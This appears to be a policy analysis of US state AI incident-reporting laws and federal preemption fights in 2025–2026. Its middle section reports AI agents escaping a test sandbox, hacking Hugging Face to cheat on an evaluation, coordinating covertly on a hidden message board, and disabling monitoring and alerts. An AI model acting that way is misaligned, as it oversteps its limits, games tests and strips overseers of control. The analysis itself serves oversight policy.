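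These exceptions apply only to the recommendation, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. They cover several of the interests that united to defeat the 2025 moratorium, but not catastrophic risk.

### Testing the legal theories on an incident report

Suppose a frontier model deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and California law requires the developer to report this privately to Cal OES. A federal lawyer trying to block the reporting requirement would have three main arguments, and each works differently against a private report than against a published safety framework.

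Conflict preemption is a weak argument in either case. No federal law forbids the company to send the report, and there is no federal incident-reporting standard that the report could interfere with. The Justice Department could say that the duty obstructs a national policy of minimal regulation, but that policy comes from the president, not Congress. A published framework might conflict with federal secrecy rules if it revealed protected information, but SB 53 lets companies make redactions to protect national security. The conflict preemption argument would be much stronger if Congress passed a federal reporting law or a court upheld an FCC standard.

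Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts strike down some state laws that interfere with interstate trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The doctrine is aimed mainly at states that favor their own businesses. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from farms that confined breeding pigs too tightly. Nearly all the pork that Californians ate came from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost, but the Court declined to treat large effects outside a state as enough to make its law invalid.

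SB 53 is easier to defend than the pork law. It applies equally to developers inside and outside California, and several of the largest are headquartered there, so it can hardly be meant to protect local firms from outsiders. Pork producers had to change their barns to keep selling in California, but a developer can report an incident without changing its model.

Under an older test that most of the justices in *Ross* kept, a challenger could still argue that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. For a private report, the burden is small. In 2024, the federal government estimated that quarterly reports on large training runs would take each company a few hundred hours a year. The deadlines differ between states, but a company can meet the shortest one everywhere. The argument is somewhat stronger against a published framework, because a company must follow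 what it publishes and usually builds one model for the whole country. But each developer writes its own framework, so California is not imposing one design on all of them.

Compelled speech is the most serious of the three arguments. The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak. Courts apply it strictly when the government makes a company give opinions on disputed subjects, and more leniently when it requires a company to disclose plain facts about a product. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law on large social media companies. Among other things, the law required them to report to the attorney general how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and the state would publish the reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because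 a company could not meet them without taking positions on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them.

An incident report under SB 53 consists mainly of facts. The company must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Explaining why an incident qualifies takes some judgment, as it does when a carmaker reports a safety defect, but the company does not have to take a public position on a political question.

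Confidentiality helps the report survive a First Amendment challenge, but it would not be enough on its own. In 2021, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment to confidential reports in which online businesses had to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the state was making companies give opinions about content. The quarterly summaries on internal use resemble those reports more than an incident report does, because they contain a company's own assessment of risk. However, the summaries concern dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, rather than whether lawful speech is suitable for children.

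The requirement to publish a framework is the most exposed to legal challenge. California requires a developer to explain publicly how it judges catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts disagree, and to act consistently with that explanation. The state could answer that the framework describes the safety of a commercial product and that the company chooses its own methods. The outcome is uncertain, and a Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. If a court struck down only the framework requirement, the requirement to report incidents privately could survive, because a developer can report a theft or a loss of control without publishing a framework.

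### Colorado

The Justice Department first went to court over a different kind of law, Colorado's 2024 AI Act (SB 24-205), which dealt with discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, schools, housing and health care. The act required developers and the businesses that used their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also required reports to the state attorney general within ninety days.

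Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the act took effect. It argued that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). On April 24, the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side. It claimed that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

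The department did not use the interstate commerce argument that comes first in the president's order. Jenner & Block noted that the department's complaint did not mention the act's possible interstate effects. An equal protection claim was convenient because federal civil rights law lets the attorney general join private suits about race or sex discrimination that she certifies as important. The same approach would not work against SB 53, which has no rules about race or sex.

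On April 27, a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the act, at the joint request of Weiser and xAI. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, though McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* describes the order as a block on the law. Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, before any court had ruled on the merits.

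The replacement, SB 26-189, regulates automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Businesses must tell people when they use such a tool and explain decisions that go against them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). People can also ask a business to correct false data and have a human reconsider the decision. But Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that legislators dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, the annual impact assessments and the ninety-day report to the attorney general. The state gave up a reporting duty even though the Justice Department's case was mainly about discrimination.

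The federal government was not solely responsible for the change. Polis, a Democrat, had urged legislators to revise the act for two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026), and he had assembled a working group before Trump signed his order. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that he had also supported the ten-year moratorium, which Weiser opposed. The lawsuit probably had more influence on the details. The new act omits the diversity exemption that the Justice Department challenged, and the agreed order prevented the state from enforcing the old act while legislators worked on the new one.

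Colorado is still bound by the case after rewriting its law, because the April order also covers any replacement passed in the same session. The order prevents Weiser from even opening an investigation until fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine expected xAI to file that request by June 11. But in late November, Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) counted xAI's 28-day filing period from the adoption of the state's final rules the week before, which would give the company until mid-December. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, when the attorney general may still be unable to enforce it.

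### Minnesota, and whether anyone has sued over frontier reporting

The Justice Department supported xAI again in August 2026, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, a filing that gives the government's views in a case between other parties.

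xAI did not win an injunction despite this support. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company sued nearly three months after the governor signed the ban and asked for an emergency order three days before the ban took effect. The court refused that request because of the delay. On September 4, it denied a longer injunction for the same reason and because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The company appealed the same day. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

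Neither case concerns SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the year's preemption disputes mentioned the Colorado suits but no challenge to either law. That is some evidence that nobody had brought a major case against them, though a news summary could miss a recent or minor filing. The Minnesota court's reasoning could make it harder for a developer who sues to get an emergency order. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Hochul signed the final RAISE Act in March, so a developer seeking urgent relief now would have to explain why it had waited.

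Developers may have other reasons not to sue. The laws cost them little, and a company that asked a court for permission to withhold reports of safety incidents would attract bad publicity. They may also hope that Congress will preempt the laws, which would spare them the risk of losing in court.

### Utah

The White House stopped, or at least helped stop, an AI reporting bill in Utah. State representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed HB 286 in the 2026 session. It would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report safety incidents to the state. On February 12, the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter. The legislature adjourned in early March without passing it.

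The letter had no legal force, so Utah could still have enacted the bill. The White House only needed enough Utah legislators to prefer not to defy a president of their own party, whether or not a court would have agreed with its theories about commerce or speech. By calling the bill "unfixable," it also left them nothing to negotiate. It could have asked Utah to copy California's definitions and deadlines if its main objection had been duplicate paperwork, or to limit the bill to child safety if it had wanted to protect state authority over that subject.

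The timing suggests the letter mattered but does not prove it. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, and many bills run out of time. EPIC reports that more than 80 percent of state AI bills fail, so HB 286 would probably have failed even without the letter, unless it had unusually strong support.

### What pressure achieved without a ruling

By late November 2026, the Justice Department's task force had not won a court ruling against any state AI law, as far as Broadband Breakfast's review shows. Even so, Colorado had repealed the law that was the administration's main target, and Utah had dropped a bill the administration opposed. The administration spent little on either result, because a letter costs almost nothing and the department joined a lawsuit that xAI had already started. States, however, have to pay lawyers, and their legislators have to consider a possible loss of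 grants even when the legal basis for withholding them is weak.

But Colorado's governor already wanted a narrower law, and Utah's Republican legislators had reason to go along with a Republican White House. Pressure achieved less where state leaders did not want to yield. After Trump signed the order, New York finished the RAISE Act, Illinois enacted its audit requirement and California passed two laws on auditors. Hochul accepted a weaker law than New York's legislature had passed, but nothing shows whether the order, the industry or her own views persuaded her.

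States as a whole also kept legislating. EPIC counts about 1,400 AI bills introduced in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 1,200 in all of 2025. Those totals are a poor measure of legislation on reporting by frontier developers, since most of the bills deal with narrow uses of AI. They also exclude bills that legislators never introduced because they feared a letter like the one sent to Utah.

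Federal pressure has mainly affected which states have reporting laws. Democratic governors signed all three existing laws, and a Utah law would have given similar information to officials of the president's own party. Those officials could have confirmed a warning from California without being dismissed as partisan opponents. They might also have kept receiving reports if Democrats controlled the White House and the three Democratic states became reluctant to embarrass it. Without Utah, the existing offices are more likely to fail at the same time for political reasons, even though the administration has not closed any of them.

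## State reporting in practice in 2026

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. Since January 1, 2026, SB 53 has also made it responsible for receiving confidential reports about AI models that few people outside the developers understand. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and the state concluded that the law did not require a report.

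### The reporting portal

Cal OES collects the reports through a secure online portal. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, the agency invites frontier developers and the public to report critical safety incidents in confidence. Large developers also use the portal to submit their summaries on internal use. Because the public can report incidents, the state may learn of them from someone other than the developer. A company hacked by an AI agent could use the portal, and so could an engineer who trains models, although SB 53 might not protect her from retaliation.

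The center that hosts the portal also enrolls local governments in a network for sharing information about cyberthreats. The center is a sensible place to send a report about stolen model weights or a hacking agent, but a report about a dangerous pathogen would need different expertise. Cal OES now employs at least one person who has studied the law closely, Michael Chen, who while at Oxford helped write a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53.

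The Cal OES page gives no figures for staff, budget or the number of reports received. Because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027, the public cannot tell how many incident reports, if any, the agency received in 2026. If it received none, the public also cannot tell whether there were no reportable incidents or developers failed to report them.

No one had to file reports with New York's office at DFS in 2026, because the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. The office will start by taking reports on the same four categories of incident as Cal OES.

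### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment, and used it to reach the internet. They then combined other flaws with stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for information that would help them cheat on the test.

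According to Xinhua's account of the state's later lawsuit, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said they accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that a larger group of 1,200 agents had used a secret message board to discuss ways to pass security tests, according to KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026). OpenAI said it had not authorized any of this.

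California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack had nonetheless seemed well suited to a law about losing control of advanced AI.

### Applying the four categories

The first category, interference with a model's weights, requires a death or injury. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's servers. Even if they had copied a model's weights, OpenAI would not have had to report it under this category, because nobody was hurt.

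The second category requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The agents' conduct fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But access to five datasets falls far short of the definition's thresholds for casualties and property damage. A court would probably expect the harm to bear some relation to those thresholds, though someone could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialized on a small scale.

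The third category is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents. Without the injury requirement, it would have had to report the attack.

The deception category is harder to rule out because it does not require harm. Using a software flaw to leave a test environment bypasses a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. A covert message board looks more like deception, particularly if the agents used it to hide their plans from the people running the test.

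The exception for tests designed to elicit deception would probably not have helped OpenAI, because this evaluation was designed to measure hacking. The remaining requirement is a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack showed that AI agents could break into a real company without human direction, which suggests that this requirement was met, although the agents were only trying to cheat on a test. The state's conclusion is sound for the first three categories but debatable for the fourth.

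People often overlook the deception category. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists only the other three. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) likewise describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialized. A developer's lawyers would read the statute itself, but they would have little reason to adopt the broader reading if state officials did not.

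A later disclosure fits the category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The exception for tests would not apply to agents doing ordinary work. If the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI, the company would have had to decide whether the concealment materially increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot tell what OpenAI decided or whether it told Cal OES.

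Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered California's law either. The law therefore treated all three companies alike, so a lenient reading for one of them does not explain why it was not triggered.

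New York's 2025 bill would probably have produced a different result, because it counted some autonomous behavior as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The state dropped that wording. Hugging Face, the first prominent victim, is based in New York.

### Who found out, and how

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13 and says the company found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced this the next day, so California officials could read about it when the public did.

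An SB 53 report would not have warned the state any sooner than OpenAI's announcement did. The 15-day deadline, counted from OpenAI's discovery, would have fallen on August 4, two weeks after the announcement. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23. A report could have given officials details that OpenAI left out of its announcement, but a broader reporting duty would have helped mainly by revealing earlier escapes, before the agents reached another company.

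That benefit depends on the developer noticing those escapes, because a company that does not monitor its agents may not know it has anything to report. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Federal agencies also relied on what OpenAI chose to disclose, since no federal rule required it to report AI safety incidents. In late September, the company said its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. A spokesperson said OpenAI had notified affected organizations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If those included the two agencies, OpenAI contacted them as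 owners of affected websites rather than as its regulators.

The public learned of the July attack because it had an outside victim and OpenAI decided to explain its own role. If an agent disables monitoring inside its developer's own network, there is no outside victim to report it. If federal officials and the developer both wanted to hide such an event, the current definition might not require the developer to tell a state.

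### The attorney general's investigation

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. He described a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). His office was also monitoring whether other AI companies complied with California law.

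He sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If those figures are right, the state learned through an investigation of more than 50 incidents that the company had not made public. The figures do not show that OpenAI broke SB 53, because a loss of control that injures nobody is usually not reportable.

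The state still considered OpenAI's answers inadequate. The complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), describes them as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages about selected incidents. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified.

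OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins of their own. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive promises to the public about safety while testing models it knew to be dangerous. No court has yet decided whether that is true.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, although a court might count violations differently. The court orders Bonta wants would matter much more to OpenAI, because they would require it to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

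An earlier complaint against OpenAI did invoke SB 53. In 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards promised in its published safety framework. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders could make such a complaint because developers must publish their frameworks, but they could not easily make one about an incident report that a developer failed to file.

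The investigation is good evidence that state officials will act independently of Washington. The White House responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary accord, which the heads of the largest AI companies signed the day before Bonta's subpoena. Bonta used compulsory powers and went to court within four months of OpenAI's announcement. But he relied on older laws and acted after the attack was public. The case shows that a state has the motive and the legal means to confront a developer, but not that officials will learn when to do so through the state's reporting law.

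### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company called the act an "important foundation for frontier AI safety". It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

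The monitoring proposal addresses a weakness, because developers cannot report what they have not noticed. But OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly. The definition closely fits the attack on Hugging Face, yet it would exclude an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching another company. The stronger cybersecurity OpenAI calls for might make such an event less likely, but the company would not necessarily have to tell the state if one occurred.

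Journalists presented the request as a reversal. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Diario TI is more cautious, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom never mentioned SB 53 by name. In it, the company asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones and warned about the cost of conflicting requirements. On that reading, OpenAI changed its emphasis but had not formally opposed the act.

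OpenAI calls its current position "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws first and Congress later bases a national standard on them. This is consistent with its 2025 letter, since both favor uniform rules. It also lets OpenAI support state laws now without supporting a permanent role for the states. Whether states would still receive reports would depend on how Congress wrote the national standard.

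The company may also have had commercial reasons. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports one technology executive's view that smaller competitors would find the new requirements harder to afford. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the attack, it also had an obvious interest in appearing responsible to regulators and investors. These motives are a reason for legislators to write the definition themselves, though they don't make the proposed monitoring less useful.

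### Efforts to widen the reporting duty

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said Newsom had made a mistake in choosing the narrower law. According to an analysis of SB 53 for a California State Assembly committee, incident reporting would ensure officials tracked "severe or high-risk events" and dealt with them promptly. The attack on Hugging Face was plainly high-risk, though its consequences were limited, so the final wording did less than the committee expected.

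On September 4, Wiener joined Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, and Daniel Didech, who wrote Illinois's, in asking AI companies to agree on a safety pact that outsiders would verify. They wrote in an open letter, covered in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), that technology was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They stressed that they did not want the pact to replace legislation. Even so, the three lawmakers were asking the companies for voluntary help less than a year after the first of their reporting laws took effect.

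On September 18, Newsom ordered two state agencies, including Cal OES, to recommend changes to the law. Their tasks included widening the duty to report to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hacks. A panel of four outside experts advised on the resulting report, which Newsom released on November 18.

The report recommends expanding the list of incidents that developers must report and cutting California's deadline from fifteen days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would give California a shorter deadline than New York or Illinois. The report also proposes extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, who may be freer to describe an incident that the company has kept quiet.

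Newsom released the recommendations in Washington and attacked Trump for leaving companies to police themselves. According to CalMatters, he is widely expected to run for president. Presidential ambition, a motive Madison would have recognized, may have helped persuade him to reconsider measures from a bill he had vetoed.

None of the recommendations had become law by the end of November, and the definition that did not cover the attack on Hugging Face remained in force. Legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

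The Carnegie Endowment published its own advice on November 10 in *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and twelve colleagues. They regard SB 53 as a way for governments to gather evidence before committing to stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, and public bodies check their claims. Singer and his colleagues conclude that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and improve its ability to assess AI models. They also argue that early decisions, such as how Cal OES sorts incident reports by urgency, will shape the system for years.

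Several contributors have since moved to organizations they wrote about: Chen to Cal OES, one author to Anthropic, and one adviser to OpenAI. According to the report, they finished their work on it before moving. Their experience makes the advice more practical, but their moves also show that few people know this field well and that they switch readily between developers and the offices that oversee them.

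### What a better definition would leave unsolved

The legislature could close the gap that the attack exposed with a short amendment. For example, it could remove the words about death and bodily injury from the loss-of-control category, and perhaps limit the reporting duty to cases where a model accesses systems without permission. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and probably those by Anthropic's models, without requiring a report every time an agent behaves oddly.

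A wider definition would also give Cal OES much more to read. If all of OpenAI's 80 or more incidents had been reportable, the agency would have received at least 80 reports from that company alone. As an illustration, if five developers each sent 80 reports a year and an analyst needed two days to assess each one, assessment alone would take 800 working days a year, or about four full-time analysts. An amendment would therefore need money for staff as well as new wording, because without enough analysts the most serious report could sit unread among dozens of minor ones.

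Even with more analysts, the agency could not check whether a report was complete. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the act gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom had said that the law "does a little, not enough." ARI's prediction largely held in 2026, since the state's investigation followed a public scandal and, by Bonta's account, met resistance even with a subpoena.

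Independent auditors could reduce that dependence on the developer, but only if they can risk offending it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The November recommendations therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself and revoking the licenses of auditors that lose their independence. This would cost more and take longer than amending a definition, because the state would first have to find enough qualified auditors.

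## Preemption bills in Congress, November 2025 to December 2026

Unlike the president's order or the Justice Department's lawsuits, a single act of Congress could end the state reporting duties. Republican leaders began seeking votes for such an act less than five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium. Three more proposals had appeared by July 2026, each offering more federal protection in return for preemption than the one before. None had become law by early December.

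### The 2025 defense bill

On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders wanted to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense policy bill every year, so lawmakers often attach unrelated measures that might fail on their own. President Trump endorsed the idea the next day. He demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

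Scalise had not released any text for the ban. If it had resembled the House moratorium, California could not have fined a developer for withholding a report under SB 53, which was due to take effect six weeks later. Unless the leaders had also added a federal reporting requirement, developers would not have had to report to any government.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the ban "a poison pill". A civil rights advocate whom Quinlan interviewed said it had nothing to do with defense and that few prominent Republicans had spoken up for it. The attempt failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on December 11.

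### The White House framework

The White House published its proposals for a federal AI law on March 20, 2026. It wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" or conflict with the national strategy of global AI dominance, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). Under the proposals, states could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, and decide how their own agencies use AI. The White House opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules and preferred to rely on existing agencies and industry standards.

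None of the main elements Lennett lists would have required frontier developers to report incidents to anyone. SB 53's reporting duties would probably have ended without a replacement. California's attorney general could still have sued a developer for deceiving the public, but he would have had to learn about the deception from someone other than the developer.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium by withdrawing from a compromise, was now drafting a preemption bill. She called it the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act and combined preemption with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. The bill was consistent with her demand in 2025 that federal protections come before preemption.

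### The Great American AI Act

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The announcement changed the debate in Washington, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that it had moved her to support a federal bill. On June 4, she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

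The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Laws on how people use AI would have stayed in force. In exchange, the draft would have required developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office saying that the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized", though the draft itself did not distinguish this from preemption.

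The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the three state laws. It explains that developers would have reported incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, as in California. Tech Times reported that state regulators would also receive the reports, but the Future of Privacy Forum names only CAISI. If only CAISI would have received them, a state attorney general could have sued a developer under the federal act without getting the reports that would show when to sue.

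The draft would have left little of SB 53 in force during the three years. It defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment. That definition would probably have covered a company's assessments of models it ran only in-house, which are the hardest for outsiders to learn about. California might have argued that it could still require reports on incidents involving models already on the market, but Trahan's office clearly expected the federal duty to replace the state one.

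*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO and several consumer groups objected to preemption. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Bullock considered the draft's federal rules the best anyone had proposed, but he opposed it because he expected courts to apply its preemption clause to many laws besides the three on frontier safety. He thought replacing only those three laws with equivalent federal rules would be a reasonable compromise.

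### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into eleven bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. They introduced the frontier safety bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as H.R. 9925 on July 23, two days after OpenAI said its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face.

The bill would require more of developers than SB 53 does. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, or any unauthorized access to its weights, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore have been reportable. Developers would have to report within 72 hours of having reason to believe an incident had occurred. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and they would apply to smaller frontier developers as well as large ones.

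The Commerce Secretary could also order a developer to stop training, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The existing reporting laws give no state that power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. The Secretary would have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days. If the Secretary sided with the developer and issued no orders, Congress would receive nothing under this provision.

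Developers would send incident reports and quarterly summaries on internal use to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. Any state's attorney general could opt in to receive both, whether or not the state had passed a law of its own, so the reports could have many more readers.

However, all fifty states would depend on one federal office for the reports, which is a common cause of failure in the terms of redundancy theory. Developers would report to the under secretary, who could write the rules for passing the reports on. The bill sets 180-day deadlines for several other regulations but only says that the under secretary "may" issue those on the opt-in. An aligned executive could leave them unwritten, write them slowly or set security conditions that few states could meet. A state could sue, but it would have no reports in the meantime.

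A small amendment would fix this by requiring developers to send each report simultaneously to Washington and to every state that had opted in. The under secretary then could not delay a state's copy.

State attorneys general who opted in could also sue developers for breaking the federal rules. But if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop. It could resume if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a developer could therefore file a suit, settle it on easy terms and ask the court to make the settlement binding, which might end the state's case.

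### What Section 9(b) would leave of SB 53

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. California might argue that SB 53 is not "new" because the state enacted it first, but a court that considered the sponsors' purpose would probably conclude that Cal OES could no longer require incident reports or summaries on internal use.

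The ban lists subjects in more detail than the June draft did, so it better protects unrelated state laws. But the draft's freeze would have ended after three years, while Section 9 has no expiry date. Section 9 would also bar some state requirements that the federal reporting duty would not replace. For example, states could not require developers to report the "material failure of a safety mitigation", but such a failure is not in itself a critical safety incident under the federal definition.

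Congress would not require an incident report for the failed safeguards in the pathogen example, and New York could no longer require one. The developer would still have to publish its risk assessments, with redactions, when it released the model, and send the under secretary an unredacted copy. So the federal government would learn of the danger, though perhaps only on the day of release.

Some of SB 53 would probably survive. Section 9 covers disclosures by developers, so California could still protect employees who took their concerns to the attorney general. That protection would matter more under the new system because the bill, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Cal OES could also keep its portal open for voluntary reports from the public. The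 bill would leave generally applicable laws in place, so the attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI under consumer protection and nuisance law could probably continue.

In a press release copied by Capitol Releases, Bullock, who had criticized the June draft, called the revised FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but noted that it still had flaws.

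### Trahan's floor

On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She has not published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

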